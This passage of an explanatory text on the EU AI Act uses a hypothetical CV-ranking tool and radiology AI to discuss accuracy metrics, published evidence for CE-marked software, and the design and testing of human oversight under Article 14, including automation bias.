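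For the ranking tool, the company's most important duty may be to state what the data are supposed to measure. The company can't calculate how many suitable applicants the tool finds until it has decided who was suitable. The easiest label to obtain is the recruiters' past decision, which treats everyone they invited as suitable. A result of 90% then means that the tool found 90% of the applicants the recruiters invited. If the recruiters wrongly rejected a good bookkeeper, a high ranking for that bookkeeper counts as an error.

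Later job performance is available only for people the employer hired, although it seems a better label than the old decisions. The company could ask two experienced recruiters to judge the CVs again without seeing the old decisions, and have a third settle their disagreements. This costs more, and the three may share some prejudices, but it at least separates the test from the decisions that trained the tool. Adding more CVs would make the figure more precise but would not correct the error caused by a bad label.

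Testing for some biases requires sensitive data, such as health data, and Article 4a allows its use under strict conditions. According to recital 9 of the European Union's 2026 amendment, deployers of high-risk systems can now use such data too, and providers can do so before their own duties start. The supermarket chain could therefore look for bias arising from how its recruiters use the tool.

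### The ranking tool at 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity

Sensitivity is the share of suitable applicants whom a tool flags, and specificity is the share of unsuitable applicants whom it doesn't flag. The Ghent company's tool gives scores from 0 to 100, so the engineers have to choose a cut-off. Suppose they flag applicants who score 60 or more and find a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%. The table shows the results for 1,000 applicants across ten vacancies, both when 100 of the applicants are suitable and when 300 are.

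| | 100 suitable | 300 suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable and flagged | 90 | 270 |
| Suitable but missed | 10 | 30 |
| Unsuitable but flagged | 180 | 140 |
| Unsuitable and not flagged | 720 | 560 |
| Share of flagged applicants who are suitable | 90 of 270, or 33% | 270 of 410, or 66% |
| Share of all applicants sorted correctly | 81% | 83% |

The share of flagged applicants who are suitable is called precision. If *p* is the share of suitable people among all applicants, then

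precision = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

Precision doubles between the two columns although the tool is the same, because there are more suitable people to find and fewer unsuitable people to flag by mistake. A brochure that promises "two out of three recommended candidates are suitable" may be true for one customer and false for another. (The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In practice, they may change too when a different kind of person applies.)

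Whether 33% is good enough depends on the intended purpose. The tool's stated purpose is to rank CVs for a recruiter who reads them. One in three flagged CVs comes from a suitable person, compared with one in ten in an unsorted pile, so the flags are useful for that purpose. If the chain instead invited everyone flagged to an interview, two out of three interviews would be with unsuitable people.

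The 80% specificity mostly affects the recruiter's time. At two minutes per CV, the 180 unsuitable applicants near the top take six hours to read, though the recruiter would have spent that time on them without the tool. The 90% sensitivity matters more to applicants because it leaves ten suitable people below the cut-off. Under the stated purpose, a recruiter still reads every CV below the cut-off before rejecting anyone, but if recruiters stop there, all ten lose their chance of an interview. The company therefore can't judge whether 90% is adequate without knowing how recruiters use the list, and only a test of recruiter and tool together can establish that.

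Plain accuracy, in the last row, is the least useful figure for this purpose. When 100 of the 1,000 applicants are suitable, the tool sorts 81% of all applicants correctly. Software that flagged nobody would sort 90% correctly, because the other 900 are unsuitable.

The number of suitable people also affects how certain the company can be about the tool's sensitivity. Suppose the company decided in advance that the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity must be at least 85%. If the tool finds 90 of 100 suitable people, the interval runs from about 83% to 94%, and the tool fails. If it finds 270 of 300, the measured sensitivity is still 90%, but the interval runs from about 86% to 93%, and the tool passes.

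Suppose that 20 of the 100 suitable applicants have foreign diplomas, and that the tool's sensitivity for them is 75%. It finds 15 of the 20 and 75 of the other 80, so the overall sensitivity is still 90%. But it misses 25% of the suitable applicants with foreign diplomas and only 6.25% of the others, a fourfold difference that nobody could see from the overall figure.

The company's statement of intended purpose includes applicants with foreign diplomas, so the company can't treat them as an unusual case. It also can't draw a firm conclusion from testing only 20 of them. If the tool finds 15 of 20, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%. If it finds 150 of 200, the range narrows to about 69% to 80%. The company has to include more of these applicants in its test before it can claim to know how well the tool works for them.

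It could also lower the cut-off for everyone. Suppose this raises sensitivity to 85% for people with foreign diplomas and to 95% overall, but reduces specificity to 70%. The tool then misses five suitable people instead of ten, but flags 270 unsuitable people instead of 180, and precision falls to 26%. More testing would make these numbers more exact, but the company would still have to decide how many extra CVs a recruiter should read so that five more suitable people are considered.

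### Who decides what is accurate enough

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, who examined the Act's use of "accuracy", argue that every performance evaluation contains decisions of this kind. They call them "techno-normative" choices because a developer makes a value judgement and then builds it into a technical procedure. Their example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of moles. Because melanoma is rare, a program that always answered "no melanoma" would be highly accurate but detect no cancer.

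They identify four choices, beginning with the developer's choice of metrics. Plain accuracy counts a missed cancer and a needless referral as equal errors, which few patients would accept. A developer can give missed cancers more weight, but must then decide how many needless examinations are as bad as one missed melanoma. Some philosophers deny that such harms have a common scale.

The next choice is how to balance several metrics. The F-score, for example, conveniently merges precision and sensitivity into one number, but readers can't tell from it which kind of error the system makes or easily work out how much weight each metric received. The paper therefore favours reporting metrics separately and documenting the reasons for any weighting.

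Measurement also involves choices, because the developer selects the test set and the method for estimating uncertainty. A test set can contain the right share of women and the right share of Black patients but still have too few Black women to reveal a problem that affects them. If photographs of the same patient appear in both the training data and the test data, the results may be a poor guide to performance on new patients. The Ghent company would face the same problem with people who applied for several vacancies.

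The last choice is the **threshold** for acceptance. A dermatologist seems a natural benchmark, but the developer has to choose between an average one and the best one. The threshold also depends on the system's role. According to the paper, software that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups should do better than dermatologists, while software that supplements visits to a general practitioner may not need to perform as well. For the ranking tool, a sensible comparison would be a recruiter who reads the same CVs without a score.

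Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that no single metric or number can define "appropriate" accuracy, and that the Act's open wording is therefore unavoidable. They expect harmonised standards to prescribe how to choose and document metrics, and to leave the value judgements to providers and, ultimately, to the authorities. They worry that providers will settle for superficial evaluations that compare models with one another and neglect the harm a system can do where people use it. They want providers to make these choices deliberately, with room for disagreement, and to document them so outsiders can examine them.

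What has since become known about the standards fits this expectation. The standards bodies had planned to cover accuracy and robustness in one document. According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, the project for a separate part on accuracy began on 4 August 2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes this draft, prEN 18229-4, as covering terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are not specific to any sector. A document for every sector can hardly state how many suitable bookkeepers a ranking tool may miss. Portail Qualité also lists international drafts on measuring the performance of classification and recommendation systems, and on evaluating systems that process language. These drafts may help the company calculate its figures consistently.

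One objection is that a provider who chooses the metric, the data and the threshold can hardly fail. The written reasons offer some protection because an authority can reject them, but it would have to argue about each system separately. The paper makes a convincing case that one threshold can't fit both skin cancer and recruitment, but a weaker case against setting one for a single use. For example, regulators could require that a recruitment tool miss no more suitable applicants than recruiters do unaided, or set a maximum difference between groups. Either rule would involve a value judgement, but a public body would make it instead of the provider.

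### When the two results differ

Suppose a company in Antwerp sells a competing tool with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, measured on a large, representative set of applications. The company bought its training data from a broker and can't find out where the CVs came from. The tool keeps no logs, and it emails rejections automatically, so no recruiter can intervene. It performs better in validation than the Ghent company's tool but fails the conformity assessment under Articles 10, 12 and 14.

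Applicants would face fewer errors with the Antwerp tool, but at 95% sensitivity it still rejects one suitable person in twenty, and with no log and no recruiter involved, nobody is likely to discover or correct the mistake. The company could add logging and a review screen fairly quickly. The missing information about the data's origin is more serious, because the company may have to retrain the tool on other CVs and validate it again.

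The opposite can happen with the X-ray software from the discussion of classification. Suppose it finds 92% of suspicious spots in its manufacturer's tests on images from three hospitals, and passes its assessment. A fourth hospital then buys it. Staff there take many images with portable machines at the bedside, and the software finds only 76% of suspicious spots. Out of 100 patients with a suspicious spot, it now misses 24 instead of 8.

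If the instructions limited the software to fixed machines, the fourth hospital used it outside its intended purpose, and the low figure doesn't contradict the assessment. If the stated purpose covered all chest X-rays, the test data did not represent the settings where the software would be used, and the assessor should have noticed. Since Article 15 requires consistent performance throughout the system's life, the manufacturer would have to correct the problem and could not rely on the earlier assessment. In either case, the hospital would have been wise to test the software on a few hundred of its own images first.

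*Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the European Union*, a literature review, reports that developers train most AI medical devices on data from a specific institution or population and validate them mainly on similar data. Good test results may therefore not carry over to other hospitals.

### The published evidence behind CE-marked imaging software

Nobody can yet study how well AI systems perform after a conformity assessment under the AI Act. The closest comparison is medical imaging software, which has needed a CE mark under medical device law for years. Researchers in the Netherlands have repeatedly measured how much published evidence supports these products.

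van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, identified 100 AI products from 54 vendors that had a CE mark by April 2020. They searched the medical database PubMed for each product and vendor name, inspected the vendors' websites and asked the vendors for papers. For 64 of the products, they found no peer-reviewed evidence of efficacy. The other 36 had 237 papers between them, and almost half of these were independent of the vendor.

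A review of 100 AI products sorted the papers about them on a six-level scale. Level 1 covers technical and clinical feasibility, and level 2 covers the accuracy of the software on its own. Level 3 covers whether the software improves a doctor's diagnosis, level 4 whether it changes treatment, level 5 whether patients do better, and level 6 whether society benefits relative to the cost. Only 18 of the 100 products had evidence at level 3 or above.

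Two later reviews used the same scale. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, repeated the count for 173 products on the market in March 2023. Antonissen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2026), in *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening*, examined 16 products available in January 2025 that analyse small growths in the lungs.

| | All radiology, 2020 | All radiology, 2023 | Lung nodules on CT, 2025 |
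|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 100 | 173 | 16 |
| Products without peer-reviewed evidence | 64% | 34% | 38% (6 products) |
| Products with evidence at level 3 or above | 18% | 31% | 50% (8 products) |
| Papers | 237 | 639 | 60 |
| Papers independent of the vendor | 49% | 45% of the 421 added | 45% |
| Prospective studies | 19% | 16% of the 421 added | 7% |

Among the 85 products in both broad reviews, the share with at least one paper rose from 39% to 81%, so many products got their first paper only after going on sale. The kind of evidence has changed less. The figures for independent and prospective studies both fell between the reviews, though by little enough to be chance. A prospective study follows patients from the start instead of using stored images, so it comes closer to real use.

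The lung review's findings are the most concerning, because several countries are introducing screening programmes in which such software could read thousands of scans. Of its 60 studies, 42 measured diagnostic accuracy, 15 examined the effect on a doctor's diagnosis and one the effect on treatment decisions. The review covered only 16 products, so its percentages are rough, but none of the studies measured whether patients lived longer or better.

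### What a missing publication proves

When a product has no publications, a hospital can't check the manufacturer's claims in the scientific literature, and independent researchers have had little chance to find mistakes. The manufacturer may still have tested the product. Device law requires clinical evidence for the CE mark, but Antonissen and colleagues note in their review of 173 products that the evidence manufacturers submit is not public. The review's searches can also miss papers that don't mention the product by name.

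Unpublished validation results are more worrying if nobody outside the company has examined them. In the 2021 review, 32 of the 100 products were in class I, the lowest risk class, for which manufacturers certified their own products. If one of these had no publication, perhaps nobody outside the company had looked at its test results. Another 53 were in class IIa, where a notified body examined the validation results among other things. Van Leeuwen and colleagues found similar products in different classes.

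The US Food and Drug Administration publishes summaries of the devices it authorises, which can reduce uncertainty about whether they were clinically tested. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* cites an examination of 903 AI devices, of which 505, or 56%, reported a clinical performance study. Only 41 of these studies were prospective and 12 randomised. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites the same examination as finding that 24% of the devices had no such study. For the remaining 20% or so, a reader can't tell whether a study took place. The second paper also reports that devices approved without clinical validation were 2.8 times as likely to be recalled. This suggests that validation matters, though companies that skip it may be careless in other ways too.

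The existence of a publication is limited evidence of a product's performance, because the paper may describe an older version, a single hospital or only some of the product's functions. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* lists one chest X-ray product that detects 124 kinds of finding and had three publications, so a buyer would have to check which findings those papers cover. Vendors also have little reason to publish bad results.

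Employers buying recruitment software have even less information than hospitals, because they have no comparable register of products and papers. Once Article 13 applies, the supermarket chain will at least receive the Ghent company's accuracy figures with the instructions. It should also ask for the test report and check that it covers the version the chain is buying and the kinds of vacancy it wants to fill.

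## Designing human oversight

At a sensitivity of 90%, the Ghent company's ranking tool puts ten of every hundred suitable applicants below the cut-off, and only a recruiter who reads past the cut-off will find them. Article 14 of the AI Act makes the company partly responsible for addressing this. It must design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively in use, and assess that design before release.

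There is little official guidance on human oversight. The Commission planned two sets of guidelines for 2026, one on the high-risk requirements and one on the duties of providers and deployers, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. Neither had appeared by the first week of December, and the standard on human oversight is still a draft. The Spanish AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), has published a guide to human oversight, developed in a pilot with companies and authorities. The guide isn't binding, but AESIA's *Practical guides for compliance with the Artificial Intelligence Act* presents the Spanish series as a basis for the Commission's own guides. The guide predates the 2026 amendment, which did not change Article 14.

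### What Article 14 requires

Article 14(1) of the Act requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, with a suitable interface (European Commission, *Article 14*, online guide to the Act). An employee who watches a screen but can't detect or change anything does not meet that standard.

Human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in intended use and in foreseeable misuse. It matters particularly where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements, so it does not replace good data and testing. The Ghent company could not have justified leaving the bias against career breaks in version 3.1 on the grounds that an alert recruiter might notice it.

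Oversight must also match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. A tool that sorts CVs for a recruiter needs less oversight than one that sends rejections, and a vacancy with 300 applicants needs a different arrangement from one with 20.

Article 14(3) provides for two kinds of oversight measures, and the provider may use either or both. The provider builds the first kind into the system, where technically feasible, and identifies the second for the deployer to carry out. This does not permit the provider to put everything in the manual, because Article 14(1) concerns the system's design and Article 9 puts design before information. For example, a rushed recruiter may ignore an instruction to open every CV, but a lock that prevents the rejection of unopened CVs still works. Software cannot give the recruiter time to read the CVs, so the deployer has to provide it.

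The legislature explained in *Recital 73*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that, where appropriate, a system should have built-in limits it can't override and should help the overseer decide if, when and how to intervene. One such limit on the ranking tool is that it has no permission to send email.

### The five abilities and their imitations

Article 14(4) lists five things that the system must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Each has a superficial substitute that can look convincing in a technical file.

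Overseers must first be able to **understand the system and monitor it**, so that they can spot anomalies. Suppose the tool normally fails to find a diploma in 4% of CVs. If the figure for one vacancy reaches 35%, the recruiter's screen could show a warning and list the CVs concerned. Oversight would be a sham if the recruiter had just an 80-page manual and a green light labelled "AI active" that shows only that the server is running.

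They must also be able to **remain aware of automation bias**, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. The tool could place a tenth of the CVs at random points in the reading queue and hide their scores until the recruiter has recorded an opinion. AESIA recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to see whether users catch them, but only in test environments, because a planted error in live use could become a real one. A pop-up every morning with the words "AI can make mistakes" and an OK button would only appear to address the bias.

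To **interpret the output**, a recruiter has to know that a score of 72 is not a 72% chance of being suitable. The screen can explain this next to the score and show the CV passages that affected it. AESIA also suggests counterfactuals, which show what would have changed the result, such as "with a bookkeeping certificate, this CV would score 81". A coloured chart of "motivation" and "team spirit" would mislead recruiters if the model never calculated either. Even honest explanations can create misplaced trust. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) cites research in which people took the mere presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, and warns that explanations can raise trust in a malfunctioning system.

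Whether recruiters can override the system in practice depends mostly on how much effort it takes. If inviting the applicant ranked 90th takes one click, as it does for the applicant ranked first, recruiters can depart from the ranking. If it takes a written justification and a manager's approval, most won't bother, even though the company can document that an override function exists. AESIA advises logging both the system's proposal and the person's final decision, which lets an inspector see whether anyone ever disagrees with the system.

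Finally, overseers must be able to **intervene or stop the system** so that it halts in a safe state. For the ranking tool, a safe state could be a list in order of arrival, with every CV still readable and all pending rejections on hold. A stop button that only hides the scores does not stop the system if the connection keeps sending them to the chain's applicant-tracking software. The safe state is harder to define for AESIA's example of a smart insulin pump, because a patient may need insulin after the software stops. AESIA therefore wants both a way to switch the system off immediately and a separate plan for keeping the service going.

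### The two-person check for biometric identification

Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a stadium with photographs of banned fans. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Read strictly, this applies even to sending a steward to ask for identification, since that is an action based on the match.

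The Act does not define "separately". According to the recital, the two people may work for the same organisation or different ones, and one may be the system's operator. The check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and it can be enough that the system automatically logs each verification. But a log with two names is weak evidence of separate verification if the second person only endorsed the first one's verdict. The sensible reading is that each person compares the images without knowing what the other decided.

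Suppose the software produces 200 false matches in a season, and each checker would wrongly confirm one in ten. If their errors are independent, both confirm only 2 of the 200 (200 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the second checker sees the first one's verdicts and accepts 70% of the 20 wrong confirmations, both confirm 14. In practice the number would be higher than 2 even if they worked separately, because the same lookalike often fools both people. The provider can help by hiding each verdict until both checkers have submitted theirs, treating disagreement as no match, and preventing one person from using two accounts.

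A football club that uses an AI system to check people against a list of banned fans should assume that the two-person check applies. Recital 17 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, defines remote identification by its function and sets no minimum size for the database. AESIA's guide could mislead the club because it distinguishes "identification", which searches a complete database, from "recognition", which compares a person with a limited group, and notes that the Act covers identification. The club could therefore conclude that its list, as a limited group, falls outside the Act's rules on identification.

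Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses are exempt from the check only where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force therefore can't use a staff shortage to exempt itself. Even with an exemption, police who search recordings after a match may not make a decision that adversely affects someone's legal position based solely on the software's output.

### What the deployer has to supply

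That limit on the police is in the European Commission's *Article 26*, which requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". For the supermarket chain, this means recruiters who can recognise a good bookkeeper from a CV, have been trained on this particular tool, and can depart from its ranking without consequences for themselves. The article doesn't mention time for oversight, which fits most naturally under "support".

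IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies asked for proof of oversight tend to point to an organisation chart. A chart shows who is responsible, but not how many files that person has to review in the time available.

The chain also has to monitor the tool and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the chain has reason to think the tool presents a risk even when recruiters follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the market surveillance authority. It also has to tell applicants that it is using the tool on them.

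Most of this depends on what the provider writes. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must describe the oversight measures, including the technical aids for interpreting output. They must also cover known circumstances that may create risks, including foreseeable misuse, and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. The Ghent company could write:

> Plan three minutes per applicant. Open every CV before you reject anyone. The score compares a CV with the requirements you entered and is not a probability of success. You may invite any applicant, whatever the score. If the tool finds no diploma in more than 10% of CVs, stop it and call us. Check the monthly override report, and ask why if it shows no overrides.

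The company can only specify in its instructions the people, hours and authority that oversight needs. The chain supplies them later, after the conformity assessment, which takes place before release and covers the tool and the instructions. No assessor visits the chain before it starts using the tool, and Article 26(3) leaves it free to organise its own resources.

Corrêa and colleagues criticise this division because the provider chooses the measures with limited knowledge of the workplace, while the Act presents the deployer as merely carrying them out. They note that the Act does not require the two to cooperate on oversight before first use. Under Article 72, providers collect information from deployers after release, when the first applicants have already been rejected. They therefore recommend that providers and deployers discuss oversight before first use. They also argue that the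 deployer's freedom to organise implies a duty to specify and test the overseers' tasks, since only the deployer knows the overseers' role.

Certain deployers, mainly public bodies, must describe their oversight in advance in a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. The European Commission has consulted on a template for this assessment (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Ghent's city council would have to write one if it used the tool to hire staff, but the supermarket chain would not.

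An assessor can narrow the gap by applying the Act's requirement that measures left to the deployer be "appropriate to be implemented by the deployer". If the company knows that its customers buy the tool to avoid reading CVs, an instruction to read them all is arguably not an appropriate measure, however clearly it is worded. Before signing a contract, the company could ask the chain how many applicants it expects and how many recruiter hours it has set aside.

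### Approving, monitoring and reviewing

Overseers can approve each decision before it takes effect, monitor the system and intervene when something goes wrong, or review decisions afterwards. AESIA uses "human-in-the-loop" for approval and "human-on-the-loop" for review after the fact, but other writers use "human-on-the-loop" for live monitoring.

| Form of oversight | What speaks for it | What rules it out |
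|---|---|---|
| Approval of each decision | A person can stop an error before it affects anyone | Decisions due in fractions of a second, or more cases than staff can examine |
| Monitoring with power to intervene | A few people can watch many decisions and halt a developing fault | Harm that occurs before anyone can react |
| Review after the fact | Reviewers have time to compare cases and find patterns | Decisions that nobody can reverse, unless another safeguard comes first |

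A parent cannot approve each stop when a ride-on toy car brakes automatically for obstacles, because the child would crash before the parent could respond. The parent can still supervise the ride and switch the car off, while the manufacturer checks the test records for missed obstacles.

Software that decides which website visitors see a job advertisement is on the high-risk list, but it can make too many decisions for people to approve each one. At a million decisions a day, spending five seconds on each would take almost 1,400 hours, or about 174 people working eight hours each. It makes more sense for someone to monitor whether women and older people see the advertisement as often as others, and to stop the campaign if they don't.

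AESIA recommends human approval for high-risk uses even at high volumes, and advises against relying on later review because the effects on people's rights may be hard to reverse. This is sound for its two examples, insulin doses and financial aid for poor families, where a doctor or an official can look at each case. It is less convincing as a general rule, and AESIA notes in its introduction that human involvement in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable. If an employer keeps the approval step but doesn't add staff as volumes grow, reviewers will start approving cases without reading them.

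Another weakness of approval is that people see only one case at a time. A recruiter who reads a single CV with a career break can't tell that the tool generally ranks such CVs too low. To detect that pattern, somebody has to compare several hundred of them.

### Oversight of the ranking tool

Under the tool's purpose statement, a recruiter must decide on every applicant, and recruitment at the chain's head office is slow enough to allow this. Suppose there are 1,000 applicants for ten vacancies. A recruiter needs two minutes to read a CV and one minute to check the highlighted passages and record a decision, so 1,000 files take 3,000 minutes, or 50 hours. If a recruiter can read attentively for five hours a day, one person needs ten working days.

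If the chain allows ten hours instead, each file gets 36 seconds. A recruiter who spends three minutes on each file will finish 200 and leave 800 unread.

In the earlier validation example, 100 of the 1,000 applicants were suitable. The tool flagged 270 people, 90 of them suitable, and reading their files takes a recruiter 13.5 hours. The other 730 files take 36.5 hours and contain ten suitable people, which is more than three and a half hours for each one found. A manager who sees those figures will want to skip the 730 files. But if nobody reads them, the tool in effect rejects those applicants by itself, which the company has excluded from the tool's intended purpose.

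A random sample of 100 of the 730 files would take only five hours to review and would contain one or two suitable people on average. It would help the chain estimate how many suitable applicants the tool misses, but it wouldn't help those outside the sample. If the chain can't find 50 hours, it should extend the deadline, add recruiters or state the requirements more clearly in the advertisement, so that fewer unsuitable people apply.

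The company could divide the measures like this:

| Task | Built into the tool | Specified for the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Read before rejecting | "Reject" stays inactive until the recruiter opens the CV, and there is no bulk rejection | Three minutes per applicant in the staffing plan |
| Judge independently | A tenth of CVs appear at random, without a score | Yearly training with deliberate errors |
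| Depart from the ranking | One click to invite anyone | No targets for agreement with the tool |
| Stop the tool | A button that holds rejections and restores order of arrival | A named recruiter who may press it without asking |
| Find patterns | Monthly figures on overrides and on applicants with career breaks | Someone outside the recruitment team who studies them |

A recruiter in a hurry will soon learn to click through CVs without reading them. The company could record how long each file stays open and warn the chain when the typical time for a vacancy drops below, say, one minute. This seems better than keeping the "Reject" button inactive for a minute, because recruiters would open several files and wait. Recording times also monitors the recruiters, so the chain should tell them about it and use the records to fix workloads rather than to discipline individuals.

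### Is a warning about automation bias enough?

One of the five abilities is awareness of automation bias, and lawyers disagree about what this requires of a provider. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they found little in the legislative history to explain why it names only this one. They mainly worry that providers will treat the clause as a duty to notify, which providers could fulfil with a paragraph in the manual.

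The wording gives providers some support. The clause requires that overseers be "enabled" to "remain aware" of a possible tendency, but it does not require the provider to reduce that tendency. The provider also controls only some of the causes. It designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the deployer determines workload, training and the working environment. If a supermarket gives its recruiters 36 seconds per file, for example, it would be odd to fine the Ghent company for the result.

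Laux and Ruschemeier argue for a stricter reading, on which providers must take measures that actually make over-reliance less likely. Their main argument is that Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, which would mean little if nobody checked whether the warnings worked. They also read Article 26 together with Article 14, so that deployers must enable awareness too, to the extent that they control the causes of over-reliance. The stricter reading fits Article 14 better, because "remain aware" suggests awareness that lasts through the working day, and a notice that recruiters dismissed months ago hardly achieves that. But the provider's duty should extend only to what it can design, specify and test.

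Enforcement is harder under either interpretation, because awareness is a state of mind. A single wrong decision doesn't prove bias, since the recruiter may simply have made a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the information overseers received and the time stamps of their decisions.

An expert also needs to know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example in which a provider treats selection as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. An employer invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test, but the employer may still consider it fair, and inviting one more woman would make the rates equal. The overseer isn't bound by the provider's threshold and has to apply discrimination law, which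 relies less on fixed percentages. If people disagree about the correct result, it is difficult to show that the software led anyone to a wrong one.

Pressure to prevent automation bias can also make people too distrustful. A provider worried about fines might show recruiters so many caveats that they ignore good advice. Researchers call the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate "algorithm aversion", and the Act doesn't mention it. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore want harmonised standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including other biases. They think the ideal would be to test every oversight arrangement experimentally, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies would impose the cost, and suggest a checklist verified by psychologists as an alternative.

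Decisions made with a system that complies with Article 14 of the AI Act may still be restricted by Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In its SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, the Court of Justice looked at whether the final decision was decisively based on the score, even though a person formally made it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even if the provider and deployer have met their duties under the AI Act. If the chain's recruiters almost always follow the ranking, their decisions could count as automated even though the chain has trained every recruiter.

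### Oversight and fairness

Corrêa and colleagues connect human oversight with fairness because a person may correct discrimination, can answer for the decision, and can respond with empathy to circumstances the software doesn't account for. They find that the Act reflects all three aims, but that its rules only partly support them.

On discrimination, they start from the aim of Article 14, which is that oversight must reduce risks to fundamental rights, including freedom from discrimination. Overseers therefore need to know which groups a system may treat badly where they use it. The Ghent company can report that the tool is weaker on foreign diplomas, but a recruiter in Brussels will see many more of those than one in Bruges. Recruiters also have their own prejudices, and the tool learned from decisions like theirs, so a human check may not make the result fairer.

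A person must be accountable because software can't be liable or compensate anyone. But the person who answers for a decision may have had little power over it. Corrêa and colleagues call the appointed overseers "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain", and note that they often lack the time, training or formal authority to reject what the system proposes. A recruiter who signs 1,000 decisions is easy to blame, but the manager who allowed ten hours for them had more influence on the outcome.

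The case for empathy is strongest where rigid rules miss something important. The paper gives the example of a teacher who talks to a failing student, learns of a learning disability or trouble at home and arranges support. A recruiter could ask about a career break before drawing conclusions from it. But people often sympathise more easily with those who resemble them, and an exception for one applicant can be unfair to another who had no chance to explain. The chain could reduce this risk by deciding in advance which circumstances to consider and inviting every applicant to mention them.

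## Testing whether human oversight works

An assessor can verify an oversight measure at three levels. For example, the Ghent company's ranking tool has a lock that stops recruiters from rejecting unopened CVs. A documentation check confirms that the technical file and the instructions describe the lock. A function test confirms that nobody can get round it, for instance with a keyboard shortcut or through the connection to the customer's own software. A user test shows whether recruiters who have to open every CV notice the suitable applicants whom the tool ranked too low.

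| Measure | Documentation check | Function test | User test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock on "Reject" | The file describes the lock | No route lets anyone reject an unopened CV | Recruiters find suitable applicants with low scores |
| Stop button | The instructions state who may press it | Pending rejections stay on hold, and the list returns to order of arrival | Recruiters press it when the tool starts to miss diplomas |
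| Training on automation bias | The company has a syllabus and attendance lists | An account without the training doesn't work | Trained recruiters catch more errors than untrained ones |

Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Only the user test measures this directly, but it is also by far the most expensive test. An assessor could probably finish the documentation checks and function tests for this tool within a week, and may be tempted to skip the user test.

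### Why checklists dominate

In December 2025, Buscemi and colleagues published a mapping of 66 verification activities to 11 requirements and 48 sub-requirements. Each activity has one or more targets: the data, the model, the provider's processes or the final product. Only 13 of the activities test behaviour. The other 53, including all seven for human oversight, are controls.

Three of the seven concern the user's choices: consent, adjustable preferences, and the option to switch the AI off. The paper lists these under oversight because it takes its headings from the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines, which group oversight with "human agency". The other four cover manual override, supervision by operators, governance of deployment, and audit trails. None of the seven mentions automation bias.

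The activity closest to a user test is assessing whether operators can supervise the system and intervene when necessary. An assessor could do this by watching operators at work. The paper's worked example is software from the truck maker Scania that detects cyberattacks inside vehicles. Its entry states that engineers verify the logged outputs before these influence final decisions, but not how many wrong outputs they caught. Buscemi and colleagues offer the mapping as a base for others to extend, so an assessor could add a user test to it.

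Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) explain in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that auditors can work through a checklist quickly, but a company can tick every item without showing that an overseer has ever caught an error. Typical items would be that someone has made the overseer aware of over-reliance, or that a stop button exists. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue in hindsight that it chose the best one possible.

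They suggest combining the two approaches by adding an empirical test where the checklist leaves doubt. Oversight of the ranking tool is in doubt from the start, because only the recruiter can protect suitable applicants who fall below the cut-off.

### What experiments have found

The experiment most relevant to recruitment comes from the Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy.

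The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants", who added up sets of four numbers for five minutes and played a game that measured how much of a loan they would repay. The researchers then trained AI models to predict the results from personal details. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, which the "fair" models left out, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat less strongly.

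Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Of the 1,411 professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair model and 477 had advice from a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

The professionals followed the fair and generic models equally often, but not very often. Even when a model clearly recommended one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

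The generic models still changed whom the professionals chose. Professionals who decided alone favoured women, while those with a generic model discriminated against women and Italians. With a fair model, the gender difference disappeared but the nationality bias remained. People can evidently ignore much of a system's advice and still reproduce its bias, because the advice they do accept shifts their choices in one direction.

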